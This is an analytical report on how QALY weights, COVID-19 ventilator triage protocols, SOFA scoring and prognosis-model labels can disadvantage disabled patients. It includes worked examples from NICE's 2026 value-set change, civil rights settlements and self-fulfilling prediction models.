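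The charge of discrimination still has some merit. If most people with a condition are disabled, a decision against its treatment mainly affects disabled people. The protection against discrimination also depends on applying QALYs to whole groups. Triage ranks individual patients, so a triage model that used QALYs would make the comparison between individuals that agencies avoid.

### States worse than death

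Negative weights cause a problem that the efficiency reply cannot solve. In Schneider's example, Alice has a severe condition with a weight of −0.1, and a new treatment would let her live ten years longer in the same health. The calculation gives 10 × −0.1 = −1 QALY, so the treatment appears to do harm, even if Alice enjoys her life and badly wants it. Refusing her would benefit nobody else, because the treatment costs nothing extra.

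The effect can spread to other patients. Bob and Claire have the same disease as Alice, but weights of 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose a drug would give each patient ten more years at an extra cost of £38,000 per patient. (Schneider's text gives the price as £19,000, but the calculations require £38,000.) For Bob and Claire alone, the drug provides an average of 3 QALYs at about £12,700 each. When Alice joins the group, the average falls to 1.67 QALYs and the cost rises to about £22,800 per QALY. That exceeds the example's £20,000 limit, so none of the three would get the drug. If Alice's weight were 0, the cost would be £19,000 per QALY and all three would get it. This drug would fall within NICE's present threshold, but a more expensive one could still be denied to all three because of Alice's weight.

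Schneider wants agencies to stop using negative weights when they value longer survival. Patients could still refuse treatment if they found their own lives unbearable. In response to the objection that patients like Alice have merely lowered their expectations, Schneider says this may be a reason to doubt how highly they rate their health, but hardly shows that they would be better off dead.

A floor at zero would stop the calculation from treating Alice's survival as a loss, but it would count ten more years of her life as worth nothing. A drug for patients who all had weights of zero would fail a cost-effectiveness test at any price.

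### Why higher weights are not a simple remedy

Raising the quality-of-life weights for disabilities would make a disabled person's survival count for more, which would seem to answer the charge of discrimination. But it would also make treating the disability count for less.

If a condition has a weight of 0.6, extending the life of someone who has it by ten years counts as 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs, and curing the condition for ten years counts as 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 QALYs. If a new survey raises the weight to 0.9, extending the life counts as 9 QALYs and the cure counts as 1. At £30,000 per QALY, the most a health service would pay for the cure drops from £120,000 to £30,000.

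Using patients' own ratings would not avoid this trade-off. A treatment that took someone from the worst state to full health would gain 1.567 QALYs a year under the new UK value set, but 0.66 under the Swedish set. The smaller gain would make it harder for people who say their lives are worth living to get treatments that improve those lives.

NICE's change of value set in 2026 had this effect. Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past NICE decisions from 37 appraisals of medicines, published between 2016 and August 2024. They estimated what each old weight would have been under the new set, using a survey of 50,000 people who had filled in both versions of the questionnaire, and left everything else in the calculations alone. Almost all the weights rose, and the lowest rose most. NICE (2026) published these median changes in April, when it consulted on the new set:

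| Type of medicine | Share of NICE's appraisals of medicines | Decisions recalculated | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Over half | 17 | 12% lower |
| Other conditions, extends life | Just over 20% | 11 | 9% lower |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | About 20% | 11 | 59% higher |

All 17 cancer decisions became more cost-effective. All 11 decisions on non-cancer medicines that did not lengthen life became less cost-effective, and the QALYs these medicines provided fell by an average of 37.5%. They treated migraine, ulcerative colitis, psoriasis, sleep apnoea and several other conditions. In the remaining group, seven decisions became more cost-effective and four became less cost-effective.

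NICE's *Equality and health inequality impact assessment* (2026) looked for other patients who might be disadvantaged. A review of 214 recent appraisals found 29 more treatments that did not extend life, for conditions including multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and hearing loss. That these treatments would follow the same pattern is an inference, because NICE did not recalculate their figures.

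NICE can multiply the QALYs from treatments for very severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, but changes in this multiplier did not soften the effect of the new value set. The multiplier changed in only two of 57 decisions, and both times it fell from 1.7 to 1.2. One of the two decisions concerned children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles.

The assessment concedes that the new value set "could lead to indirect discrimination" against disabled people whose treatments improve life without prolonging it. Other disabled people should benefit, including people with cancer, which British law counts as a disability. NICE considers the risk justified because the new set is more accurate and applies equally to every treatment. To limit the harm, it plans to train its committees. They can already accept other measures of quality of life when the EQ-5D works badly for a condition,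 and can be more flexible about cost when a treatment reduces health inequalities.

Applying the same weights to everyone is a weak defence, because indirect discrimination means applying one rule to everyone when it puts a particular group at a disadvantage. Accuracy is a better defence. Keeping weights from the 1990s because they happened to favour certain drugs would be hard to justify, and if the new weights are right, the old ones undervalued drugs that keep people alive. The new weights reflect public preferences more accurately, but that doesn't settle whether those preferences should decide the matter.

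On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed in an interim methods statement that it would adopt the new set for appraisals of medicines and for guidelines. Lamb (2026) reports the decision in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, the drug companies' trade body. The association did its own study of 71 appraisals and warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. Its members sell those medicines, but its results agree with NICE's on which types of treatment gain and lose. Neither Biz and colleagues nor NICE worked out how many past recommendations would have changed under the new set. Under the April proposal, the new set would apply only to evaluations that began after NICE updated its manuals, and NICE would not reopen old decisions just to use it.

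### Measures that value added years equally

Some economists would rather keep the quality-of-life weight from reducing the value of extra years of life. Interest in this idea has grown in the United States since Congress restricted the use of QALYs in Medicare's drug price negotiations. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024) compares three alternatives: equal value of life years, health years in total, and generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE).

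In a simplified version, the old treatment gives a patient T0 years at weight q0, and the new one gives T1 years at weight q1. If the new treatment lengthens life, its benefit is:

- QALYs: T1 × q1 − T0 × q0
- Equal value of life years: (T1 − T0) + T0 × (q1 − q0)
- Health years in total: (T1 − T0) + T1 × (q1 − q0)
- GRACE: [(T1 − T0) × W(q1) + T0 × (W(q1) − W(q0))] ÷ W(b)

Equal value of life years counts each added year as a full year, and counts better health only during the years the patient would have lived anyway. Health years in total also counts better health during the added years. GRACE divides everything by W(b), the value of the patient's health before the illness, where b is the weight for that earlier health and W converts a weight into how much the patient values that level of health.

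The table applies the measures to four invented patients. The first three would die at once without treatment. Treatment gives them ten more years but does not change their weight. The fourth would live for ten years with or without treatment. For simplicity, W equals the weight.

| Effect of treatment | QALYs | Equal value of life years | Health years in total | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a nondisabled patient (weight 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
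| Saves a patient with a long-standing disability (weight 0.6) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Saves a patient newly disabled by the illness (weight 0.6) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Cures a long-standing disability (weight 0.6 to 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.7 |

All three alternatives give a patient with a long-standing disability the same credit for survival as a nondisabled patient. GRACE does not give a newly disabled patient the same credit, because it compares life after the illness with the patient's full health before it. Two people with the same paralysis could therefore have different priority for a ventilator, depending on whether they were paralysed last year or last week.

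For treatments that don't lengthen life, both the equal value of life years measure and the health years in total measure give the same result as QALYs, so neither would have changed the 11 decisions on such medicines.

The equal value of life years measure also gives different totals for the same benefit, depending on whether it comes from one treatment or two. Extending someone's life by ten years at a quality weight of 0.6 counts as 10, and then curing their disability for those years counts as another 4, for a total of 14. A single treatment that did both would count as only 10. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses the value of drugs, nevertheless uses this measure.

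Health years in total gives 14 for the single treatment, so it passes this test. But Lakdawalla and Doctor show that both measures can become inconsistent when the usual treatment changes, and can sometimes disadvantage the disabled people they were meant to protect. They recommend GRACE, whose values do add up. They acknowledge that it doesn't always prevent discrimination, and that its guarantee for people with permanent disabilities depends on assumptions about how people feel about risks to their health.

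### QALYs inside a triage or prognosis model

NICE's calculations are about which treatments to fund, and none involves a trained model. They are good evidence that the choice of weights changes the results, and they show what effect those weights would have in hospital software, but they don't show how often developers build them in.

Suppose the two 45-year-olds with pneumonia both survive for ten years. If a value set gives the patient with the spinal injury a weight of 0.6, a label in QALYs would be 6 for that patient and 10 for the other. A model that learned such labels perfectly would rank the patient with the injury lower.

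The label would also depend on which value set the developer chose. Biz and colleagues found pairs of health states that the old and new UK sets rank in opposite orders. The same questionnaire answers from two patients could therefore train a model to treat the first patient's outcome as better under one set and the second patient's as better under the other. If the developer records only the final QALY figure, nobody can check whether the choice of set changed the order.

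Weights could enter after training as well, through the threshold at which a hospital acts on a prediction. Imagine a program that estimates the risk that a patient will die without a bed in intensive care. The bed would prevent the death and give the patient ten more years, but using it would cost other patients an expected 0.3 QALYs. The hospital should offer the bed if

risk × 10 × weight > 0.3

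The risk threshold is 3% for a patient with a weight of 1 and 5% for a patient with a weight of 0.6. Two patients with a 4% risk, one at each weight, would get different decisions, although the prediction was the same and may have been perfectly accurate for both. An audit of the predictions alone would miss this difference. The weight would matter less if the only drawback of treatment were a risk to the patient's remaining years, because the weight would then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

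In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward. If the reward were QALYs, negative weights would be dangerous. Each extra year of Alice's life would reduce the total by 0.1, so the program would learn to avoid treatments that kept her alive. Setting the lowest weight at zero would remove that incentive, but the program would still have no reason to save her.

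A developer might also ask a language model to play the part of survey participants and answer time trade-off questions, which would be much cheaper than 1,200 interviews. But the model has no health of its own to trade, and its answers would depend on what people had written about life with each condition. If most of those people had never lived with the condition, the weights could repeat the public's mistakes while looking like new evidence. Comparing the answers with the public value set would not reveal the problem, because both could be wrong in the same direction, so the developer would need ratings from people who have the condition.

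## Ventilator protocols in the COVID-19 pandemic

When Covid-19 reached the United States in early 2020, hospitals feared running out of ventilators. Many states already had crisis standards of care, which are rules for deciding who gets treatment when an emergency leaves too little for everyone. Clinicians and bioethicists had written most of them, with little public scrutiny. These rules ranked individual patients against each other, unlike health agencies' QALY calculations.

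### How a protocol ranked patients

The rules differed from state to state, but a protocol could have up to five steps:

1. Exclusions: staff checked whether the patient had a condition that ruled out intensive care altogether.
2. Acute illness: a triage team worked out the patient's SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives 0 to 4 points each for failure of the brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher score usually meant lower priority.
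3. Longer-term survival: the team added points for other illnesses likely to shorten the patient's life.
4. Tie-breakers: if two patients had equal scores, the team chose by age, by lottery or by some other rule.
5. Reallocation: the team scored everyone again after a few days, and could take a ventilator from a patient who was not improving and give it to someone else.

The University of Pittsburgh's influential version, *Model hospital policy for allocation of ventilators* (White, 2020), left out the exclusions and gave every eligible patient a score from 1 to 8, with priority for the lowest scores. Organ failure accounted for 1 to 4 points. Other illnesses added 2 points if the patient was more likely than not to die within five years, or 4 points if within one year. A patient with mild organ failure and an illness likely to kill them within five years would score 1 + 2 = 3. Someone with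 worse organ failure but no other illness might score 2 and would go first on the raw scores. According to Suresh, in *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*, hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the framework or were doing so.

Protocols often assigned a separate team to rank patients. One hospital policy, *Allocation of Scarce Resources During Public Health Emergency*, barred team members from decisions about their own patients and required new scores after 48 and 96 hours. Oregon's *Crisis Care Triage Algorithm* (2022) was a flowchart that required staff to pause and check for bias before calculating the score. Ties were settled by a blinded random draw.

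### Exclusions, quality of life and long-term survival

Discrimination was most visible in protocols that listed diagnoses as grounds for exclusion. *No protocol and no liability* notes that federal officials reviewed Alabama's 2010 criteria, which allegedly discriminated against people with intellectual disabilities. *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts* cites a 2020 review that found public ventilator guidelines in 26 states. Eleven of these excluded some adults, and eight listed severe, irreversible neurological injury or disease. Another review, cited in *Health Risks and Consequences of a COVID-19 Infection for People with Disabilities*, found that a much higher share of states, 70%, had exclusions for a low chance of immediate survival, with examples such as severe dementia.

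In *The Treatment of Disability under Crisis Standards*, Ne'eman and colleagues (2021) trace many of the exclusion lists to an influenza plan that Ontario drew up in 2004. One item excluded people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease, if they could blow out less than 30% of the expected amount of air in one second. The stated reason was that over half of such patients would die within one to two years, but that figure came from a 1992 study of patients from the 1970s and 1980s. People with lungs this weak were already living longer when Ontario wrote its plan. States then copied the item into their own rules without checking it, so a model trained on those rules would have learned a death rate that was decades out of date.

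Explicit quality-of-life criteria were rare. Ne'eman and colleagues found that state plans avoided or prohibited them, and they count this as an early success for disability groups. But some plans used related criteria. Washington State recommended palliative care, which aims at comfort, for patients with "loss of reserves in energy, physical ability, cognition and general health". Other plans excluded some people who needed help with daily activities such as washing and dressing. A new need for help may be a sign of failing health in an 85-year-old, but a long-standing need in a 45-year-old with an old spinal injury would be weak evidence of whether the patient could survive pneumonia.

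Doctors could also apply such judgements without a protocol. *Inequitable care delivery toward COVID-19 positive people of color* reports interviews in which participants described staff who did not give disabled people critical care because they thought disabled people had a lower quality of life. The interviews are evidence that this happened, but they don't show how often.

The effect of considering long-term survival depended largely on the time window a plan used. The patient with the spinal injury would probably live at least five years after recovering from pneumonia, so they would get no extra points under Pittsburgh's original rule. That rule would still have lowered the priority of someone with a progressive muscle disease, even if they were as likely as anyone else to leave hospital alive. Some states used a ten-year window, which could have lowered the priority of more people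 with stable disabilities.

### How the SOFA score can misread a disability

A SOFA score can count a lasting impairment as a new one, even though SOFA is meant to measure how ill a patient is now and so seems the least controversial part of a protocol. This can happen because SOFA's brain points come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside test for acute brain injury.

The coma scale gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement, so a fully alert person scores 15. The patient in the example is alert but does not speak. If the doctor gives the minimum of 1 for speech, the score is

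4 + 1 + 6 = 11

Under the original SOFA cut-offs, which *Innate Immune Response After Cardiac Arrest (INNATUS)* lists, a coma score of 13 or 14 adds 1 point, 10 to 12 adds 2, 6 to 9 adds 3, and anything lower adds 4. The patient therefore gets 2 points for brain failure without having any. Suppose the pneumonia affects both 45-year-olds in exactly the same way:

| Organ system | Patient with the spinal injury | Patient without a disability |
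|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 3 | 3 |
| Circulation | 3 | 3 |
| Kidneys | 1 | 1 |
| Liver and blood clotting | 0 | 0 |
| Brain | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

Ontario's influenza plan gave the highest priority, coloured red, to patients with a score of 7 or less or with only one failing organ. Patients with scores from 8 to 11 were yellow and had to wait until the red patients had ventilators. Patients with scores above 11 did not get one. Here the patient without a disability would be red and the patient with the spinal injury would be yellow, only because the latter does not speak. If both had 10 points from other organs, the patient without a disability would be yellow, but the patient with the spinal injury would have 12 points and would not get a ventilator.

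The error would be larger if the injury had also paralysed the patient's arms and legs and a careless doctor recorded no response to a request to move. The coma score would then be 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which adds 3 points.

Death rates among other patients indicate what a two-point difference means. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published results for 337,972 intensive care admissions in three databases in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*. Of patients with an original SOFA score of 7, 11.6% died in intensive care, compared with 16.9% of those with a score of 9. The false points would raise the patient's apparent risk of death by almost half. The same data cast doubt on Ontario's upper cut-off. About 41% of patients with scores above 11 died in intensive care, so most patients above the cut-off survived at least their stay there. Few of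 these admissions took place during an emergency with rationing, when survival might be worse.

Doctors could correct the mistake by comparing patients with their usual state. A patient who never speaks would then get 0 brain points. Ne'eman and colleagues argue that this change simply makes the score valid for its intended purpose. Removing the coma scale for everyone would be a worse remedy, because *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* found that the brain points were the component of the newer score that best predicted death within 30 days.

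### The revised score

In October 2025, Ranzani and colleagues published SOFA-2, the first revision of the SOFA score in almost 30 years, based on expert panels and 3.34 million intensive care records from nine countries. It solves the problem for only some patients who do not speak.

A coma score from 9 to 12 still adds 2 points, so a patient whose doctor records 11 gets the same penalty as before. But a patient who can give a thumbs-up, make a fist or make a peace sign on request now gets 0. When staff cannot assess all three parts of the coma scale, they must now use the movement part alone. The patient's points therefore depend on whether the doctor records silence as a failed speech test or as a test that could not be done.

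Someone with paralysed hands cannot make any of the three gestures, and the scoring table lists no substitute such as blinking or sticking out the tongue. A doctor who knows the coma scale well may accept one of these, but a computer that fills in the score from a form will count it only if the form has a place for it.

SOFA-2 may have made matters worse for people on long-term dialysis, which does the work of failed kidneys, because it gives them the maximum 4 kidney points even on days between sessions. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* supports the fixed score because local practice used to vary. In triage, however, the fixed score would put these patients at a 4-point disadvantage before anyone assessed their acute illness. Massachusetts's 2020 rules instead limited patients with chronic kidney disease to 2 points for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when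 kidneys fail, partly because the disease is more common among Black patients.

SOFA's designers did not intend it for choosing between patients. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that the original score described organ failure and was not meant to forecast death. Ranzani and colleagues likewise wanted SOFA-2 to describe organ failure better, not to compete with prognostic scores.

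### The Clinical Frailty Scale in Britain

In its critical care guideline of 20 March 2020, NICE told hospitals in England to assess adults with the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). Doctors were to consider whether intensive care was appropriate for patients who scored 5 or more. People who depend completely on others for personal care score 7, whatever the cause, so a disability alone could put someone above that threshold.

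Researchers had developed the Clinical Frailty Scale for older people, in whom growing dependence often means declining health. But a 30-year-old with cerebral palsy may have needed the same help since childhood. After protests from disability groups, NICE amended its COVID-19 critical care guideline on 25 March 2020. It told doctors not to use the scale for younger people, or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and to assess these patients individually instead.

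In *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks*, Zhu, Brenna and colleagues (2022) describe a draft Ontario Covid protocol that used frailty scores and dependence in daily activities to identify patients with a predicted risk of death above 80%. They object that the frailty scale treats limited mobility as a sign of poor reserves and hours of care as a measure of ill health.

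### The federal civil rights complaints

In March 2020, American disability groups began filing complaints with the Office for Civil Rights of the federal health department. On 28 March the office warned hospitals not to deny care on the basis of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life or judgements about a disabled person's worth. It then settled complaints with individual states or helped them rewrite their rules. The Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* lists the results:

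| Date | State | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 | Alabama | Withdrew its 2010 criteria and agreed not to single out certain disabilities or use age cut-offs in future |
| 16 April 2020 | Pennsylvania | Stopped giving lower priority automatically to people with particular disabilities, and required individual assessments |
| 26 June 2020 | Tennessee | Ended exclusions by diagnosis, replaced long-term life expectancy with the risk of imminent death, required adjustments to SOFA and protected patients' own ventilators |
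| 20 August 2020 | Utah | Made similar changes, and banned blanket do-not-resuscitate policies and pressure on patients to give up treatment |
| 14 January 2021 | North Carolina | Prohibited the use of long-term life expectancy, exclusions by category and expected length of treatment, and added protections like Utah's |
| 25 May 2021 | Arizona | Adopted largely the same prohibitions and protections as North Carolina |

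The early agreements dealt with explicit exclusions, but Tennessee's went further. The Center for Public Representation, a legal advocacy group that helped bring the complaints, describes it as the first to deal with adjustments to SOFA and with personal ventilators. People who used ventilators at home had feared that a hospital might give their machine to another patient. Tennessee also barred hospitals from ranking patients by how long they would need treatment because of age or disability.

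Utah removed an age-based tie-breaker in November 2020. North Carolina's case affected the North Carolina Healthcare Association's *Protocol for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Critical Care Resources in a Pandemic* (2020), which was adapted from Pittsburgh's policy. The January 2021 announcement also covered two regional groups in Texas and the Indian Health Service. The University of Pittsburgh's revised policy, *Allocation of Critical Care in Public Health Emergency* (2021), kept the 1-to-8 scale but added three equity considerations.

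These were agreements with particular authorities, not court rulings, and other states could keep their old rules. In 2024, a federal rule addressed disability discrimination in medical treatment more generally.

Ne'eman and colleagues tracked changes nationally up to January 2021. They checked 58 plans from 35 states for categorical exclusions, consideration of long-term survival or expected resource use, protection of personal ventilators, and adjustments to scores such as SOFA. Seventeen states revised their plans during the pandemic, and 12 of them made their latest revisions after May 2020. These later revisions were less likely than the early ones to contain exclusions and more likely to require score adjustments.

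Most of the 23 revisions moved towards what disability groups wanted. The exceptions were Vermont, which added exclusions, and Alabama, Arizona and New Mexico, which added long-term survival as a criterion. Arizona reversed this change in its 2021 agreement. Eighteen states had not changed their plans, and nine of those plans dated from before the pandemic.

Long-term survival was the hardest criterion to remove, though the study may understate the progress. It counted any forecast beyond the first days or weeks after discharge as long-term, so a state that cut its window from ten years to six months would show no improvement. The study also measured success by the disability movement's priorities, and Ne'eman had done paid work for the civil rights office, but the changes in the plans are on the public record. The study doesn't prove that the complaints caused the changes, since wider publicity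 may have had the same effect.

### Should the patients most likely to survive go first?

In *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic*, the legal scholar Govind Persad defends triage based on patients' chances of survival, but opposes quality-of-life criteria and exclusions for people who need help with daily activities. Mello, Persad and White (2020), in *Respecting Disability Rights*, also hold that bans on discrimination still apply during an emergency. Persad's critics accept part of his position. Ne'eman and colleagues, and the major disability groups they cite, think that ranking patients by their short-term risk of death is lawful in a crisis.

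The disagreement is over whether a rule can be fair to disabled people when it helps some of them at the expense of others. Persad argues that triage based on evidence would save more disabled people overall. Suppose, for example, that twenty patients will die without a ventilator and only ten ventilators are available. With a ventilator, ten of the patients have an 80% chance of survival and the other ten have a 40% chance. Five patients in the first group and six in the second are disabled.

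| | Lottery | Best chances first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors | 6 | 8 |
| Expected disabled survivors | 3.2 | 4 |

Ranking saves more people, including more disabled people. But it saves none of the six disabled patients with poorer chances of survival, while a lottery would save an average of 1.2 of them. Ranking's advantage for disabled people also depends on how many of them have better chances. If only two of the patients with better chances were disabled, ranking would save an average of 1.6 disabled people and a lottery would save 2.

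Ne'eman and colleagues, who cite the law professor Samuel Bagenstos, reply that civil rights belong to individuals, so a hospital can't justify discriminating against one disabled person by pointing to others who benefit. This argument is convincing when a protocol excludes a patient by diagnosis or misreads their silence, because that patient may have the same chance of survival as anyone else. It is less convincing when the patient's chance really is lower. The critics accept ranking by short-term risk, which also favours some disabled people over others.

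They argue that triage may consider short-term but not long-term survival because the purpose of emergency treatment is to save lives, not to maximise years of life. In December 2020 the National Academy of Medicine, the American Medical Association and other bodies took a similar line. The only survival criterion they endorsed was the "likelihood of death prior to or imminently after hospital discharge". But someone who thinks the purpose of treatment is to give people more time will not accept this premise. Suppose two patients are equally likely to leave hospital, but one will almost certainly die of cancer within three months. Under the narrow rule, they have equal claims to the last ventilator, which many people would find hard to accept.

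The critics' arguments are stronger against forecasts that reach years ahead. Life expectancy partly reflects poverty, poor care and how much research a society has funded, so a rule based on it can penalise patients for earlier neglect. People with cystic fibrosis or HIV now live much longer because of research that activists fought for. Forecasts can also be wrong or out of date, as the one behind the cystic fibrosis exclusion was. These problems don't rule out every forecast, but they are a reason to trust a one-month forecast more than a ten-year one.

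A related dispute concerns patients who need a ventilator for longer. If one patient needs 20 days and two others need 10 days each, one machine could save either the first patient or the other two. Ne'eman and colleagues concede that ignoring how long patients need a ventilator will lead to more deaths. But they argue that disability law requires society to accept some inefficiency for the sake of equality, and that hospitals in a pandemic can't predict what they will need in two weeks. *Valuing lives*, a legal analysis written before Covid-19, suggests that some extra time could count as a reasonable adjustment for disability, but that the argument weakens as the extra time increases.

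Zhu and colleagues go further than most critics and question whether saving the most lives is an adequate standard of justice. They want protocols to protect people's ability to lead full lives in many different ways, but do not turn this into a rule for choosing between two patients. *Understanding the Distributive Equity Framework for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources* offers a compromise in which priority depends on both how badly off patients are and how much they would benefit.

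### How well SOFA predicted death

Persad's argument requires a score that can identify which patients will survive. Ranzani and colleagues calculated a pooled area under the curve of 0.77 for the original SOFA and 0.79 for SOFA-2, where 0.5 is no better than chance. An earlier review of 18 studies found values from 0.61 to 0.88 for the original score.

These figures come from general intensive care, where some patients are much sicker than others. Patients competing for a ventilator in a pandemic have the same disease and are all very ill, so their chances of survival are harder to tell apart. Ne'eman and colleagues cite the National Academy of Medicine's conclusion that such scores were not reliable for Covid-19. A 2021 study summarised by the Network for Public Health Law found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients compared with White patients, which would have put Black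 patients at a disadvantage in triage.

Ranking patients by a weak score may still save more people than a lottery, because very high and very low scores carry some information. But the expected gain shrinks as the predictions get worse, and small differences in score, such as the two false points in the worked example, become a poor reason to choose one patient over another.

### Whether hospitals used the protocols, and whether models learned from them

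Hospitals seldom put the protocols formally into effect. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022), a review by a US government emergency-preparedness programme, found that nine state governments declared crisis standards. In 11 other states, hospitals or a hospital association did so on their own. Almost every state reached crisis conditions at times, but the review concludes that triage of critical care "was never systematically required". A declaration could also cover staffing or legal protection, so it does not mean that anyone lost a ventilator because of a score.

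The written rules therefore show what officials were prepared to do, but give little indication of how many disabled people went without treatment. Some doctors may have rationed care informally, as the interviews suggest, but those decisions would not appear in any triage score.

No developer is known to have built one of these state protocols into a trained model or used its rankings as labels. Few real rankings would be available to learn from. A developer could generate rankings by applying a protocol to old hospital records, but these labels would contain all of the protocol's assumptions and some random error. Raters who applied the University of California's policy to the same intensive care patients agreed relatively poorly on who should have priority.

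At a hospital in Hebei, China, the records system calculated SOFA scores automatically from hourly data. *Integrating dynamic SOFA changes and age to predict 28-day mortality* reports a machine-learning model that used such scores to predict death but did not ration treatment. Lobo and colleagues expect SOFA-2 to feed into AI tools that support doctors' decisions. If staff enter a coma score of 11 for a patient who never speaks, an automatic calculator will include the resulting two points in every update. To correct this, a hospital would have to record the patient's usual score and program the calculator to use it.

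## How prognosis labels are made: limited treatment and the definition of a poor outcome

Hospitals seldom use their pandemic ventilator protocols, but doctors limit treatment for many very sick patients even in ordinary times. A treatment limitation is a decision, such as a do-not-resuscitate order, to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Doctors often make this decision because they expect a poor recovery. If the patient then dies, developers who train a prognosis model on the hospital's records usually treat that death as the true outcome of the illness.

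*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, an imaginary 62-year-old who remains in a coma after doctors restart his heart. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and the doctors expect that if he ever woke, he would have a lasting disorder of consciousness and a very poor quality of life. They and his family agree to withdraw treatment, and he dies. The paper accepts that this decision can be highly reasonable, but if the forecast was wrong, nobody will find out. Such a forecast is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it causes the outcome it predicts and so looks accurate.

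According to *Burying our mistakes*, up to 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow withheld or withdrawn treatment. In two Dutch trauma centres, *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* found that 71% of hospital deaths came after doctors withdrew treatment. Doctors sometimes limit treatment even when the prognosis is uncertain. Among the coma patients in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, they did so early for about a third of those whose prognosis was indeterminate.

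Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, in which an outcome can be observed only if someone first makes a particular decision. For example, a bank finds out whether a customer repays a loan only if it lends the money, and a hospital finds out whether a coma patient would recover with full treatment only if it continues the treatment.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has treated 200 coma patients, half of whom had a disability before the coma. With full treatment, every patient would have had a 40% chance of recovery. Doctors withdrew treatment from 50 of the disabled patients and 20 of the others, choosing them at random, and all 70 died.

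| | Disabled patients | Nondisabled patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of recovery with full treatment | 40% | 40% |
| Treatment withdrawn | 50 | 20 |
| Treatment continued | 50 | 80 |
| Recorded recoveries | 20 | 32 |
| Recorded recovery rate | 20% | 32% |

A model trained on these records would predict a 20% chance of recovery for a disabled patient and 32% for a nondisabled patient. It would be perfectly calibrated, because in each group the predicted rate equals the recorded rate. But a family that asks what will happen if treatment continues should hear 40% in both cases. The model has learned a mixture of biology and doctors' habits:

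recorded recovery rate = chance of recovery with treatment × chance that doctors continue treatment

For the disabled patients this is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and for the others it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Dropping the 70 patients whose treatment ended early would correct the model's predictions, but only because the doctors chose at random. This would leave 20 recoveries among 50 disabled patients and 32 among 80 nondisabled patients, so the model would correctly predict a 40% chance of recovery for everyone.

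In practice, doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the patients who look worst. Suppose half of each group had a 60% chance of recovery and half had a 20% chance, so the average is still 40%, and doctors withdrew treatment only from patients with the 20% chance. The 50 disabled patients who kept their treatment would all have the 60% chance, and 30 would recover. Of the 80 nondisabled patients who kept theirs, 36 would recover, or 45%. Dropping the patients whose treatment was withdrawn would now overstate both groups' chances of recovery and make disabled patients seem more likely to recover than nondisabled patients. More detailed inputs would not fully solve this, because the records contain no information about how disabled patients with a 20% chance fare when treatment continues.

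Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe the same mistake in published models. They cite a review of 58 studies that forecast outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, but the main stated purpose of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This has the same fault as dropping those patients, but to a lesser degree.

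Past treatment can also make patients look safer than they are. Van Geloven and colleagues retell the case of a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. Hospitals had given these patients intensive care, which is why so many survived. If doctors had sent them home because of the low score, more of them would probably have died.

### When a hospital acts on the model

In the simpler version of the example, every patient had a 40% chance of recovering with continued treatment. Suppose the hospital adopts the model and continues treatment only for patients with a predicted chance of at least 25%. Of the next 200 patients, it withdraws treatment from all 100 who are disabled, and they die. It treats all 100 nondisabled patients, and 40 recover. Total recoveries fall from 52 to 40.

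The model now appears to work much better. Its area under the curve, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.58 to 0.81. Some patients with low scores used to recover, but none do now because the hospital stops treating them. If the developer retrains the model on the new records, it will predict a 0% chance of recovery for disabled patients.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen under fairly ordinary conditions. They define a model as self-fulfilling if its area under the curve (AUC) stays the same or rises once doctors use it:

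AUC after ≥ AUC before

And they define it as harmful to a group if the group's outcomes get worse. When the outcome is a good one, such as recovery, that means

P(recovery | group) after < P(recovery | group) before

A model can meet both conditions. Suppose a treatment helps everyone and doctors used to give it to every patient, but the hospital now reserves it for patients with good forecasts. The patients who lose treatment do worse. The model had already given them low scores, so its AUC rises. The proof does not depend on the model's initial accuracy.

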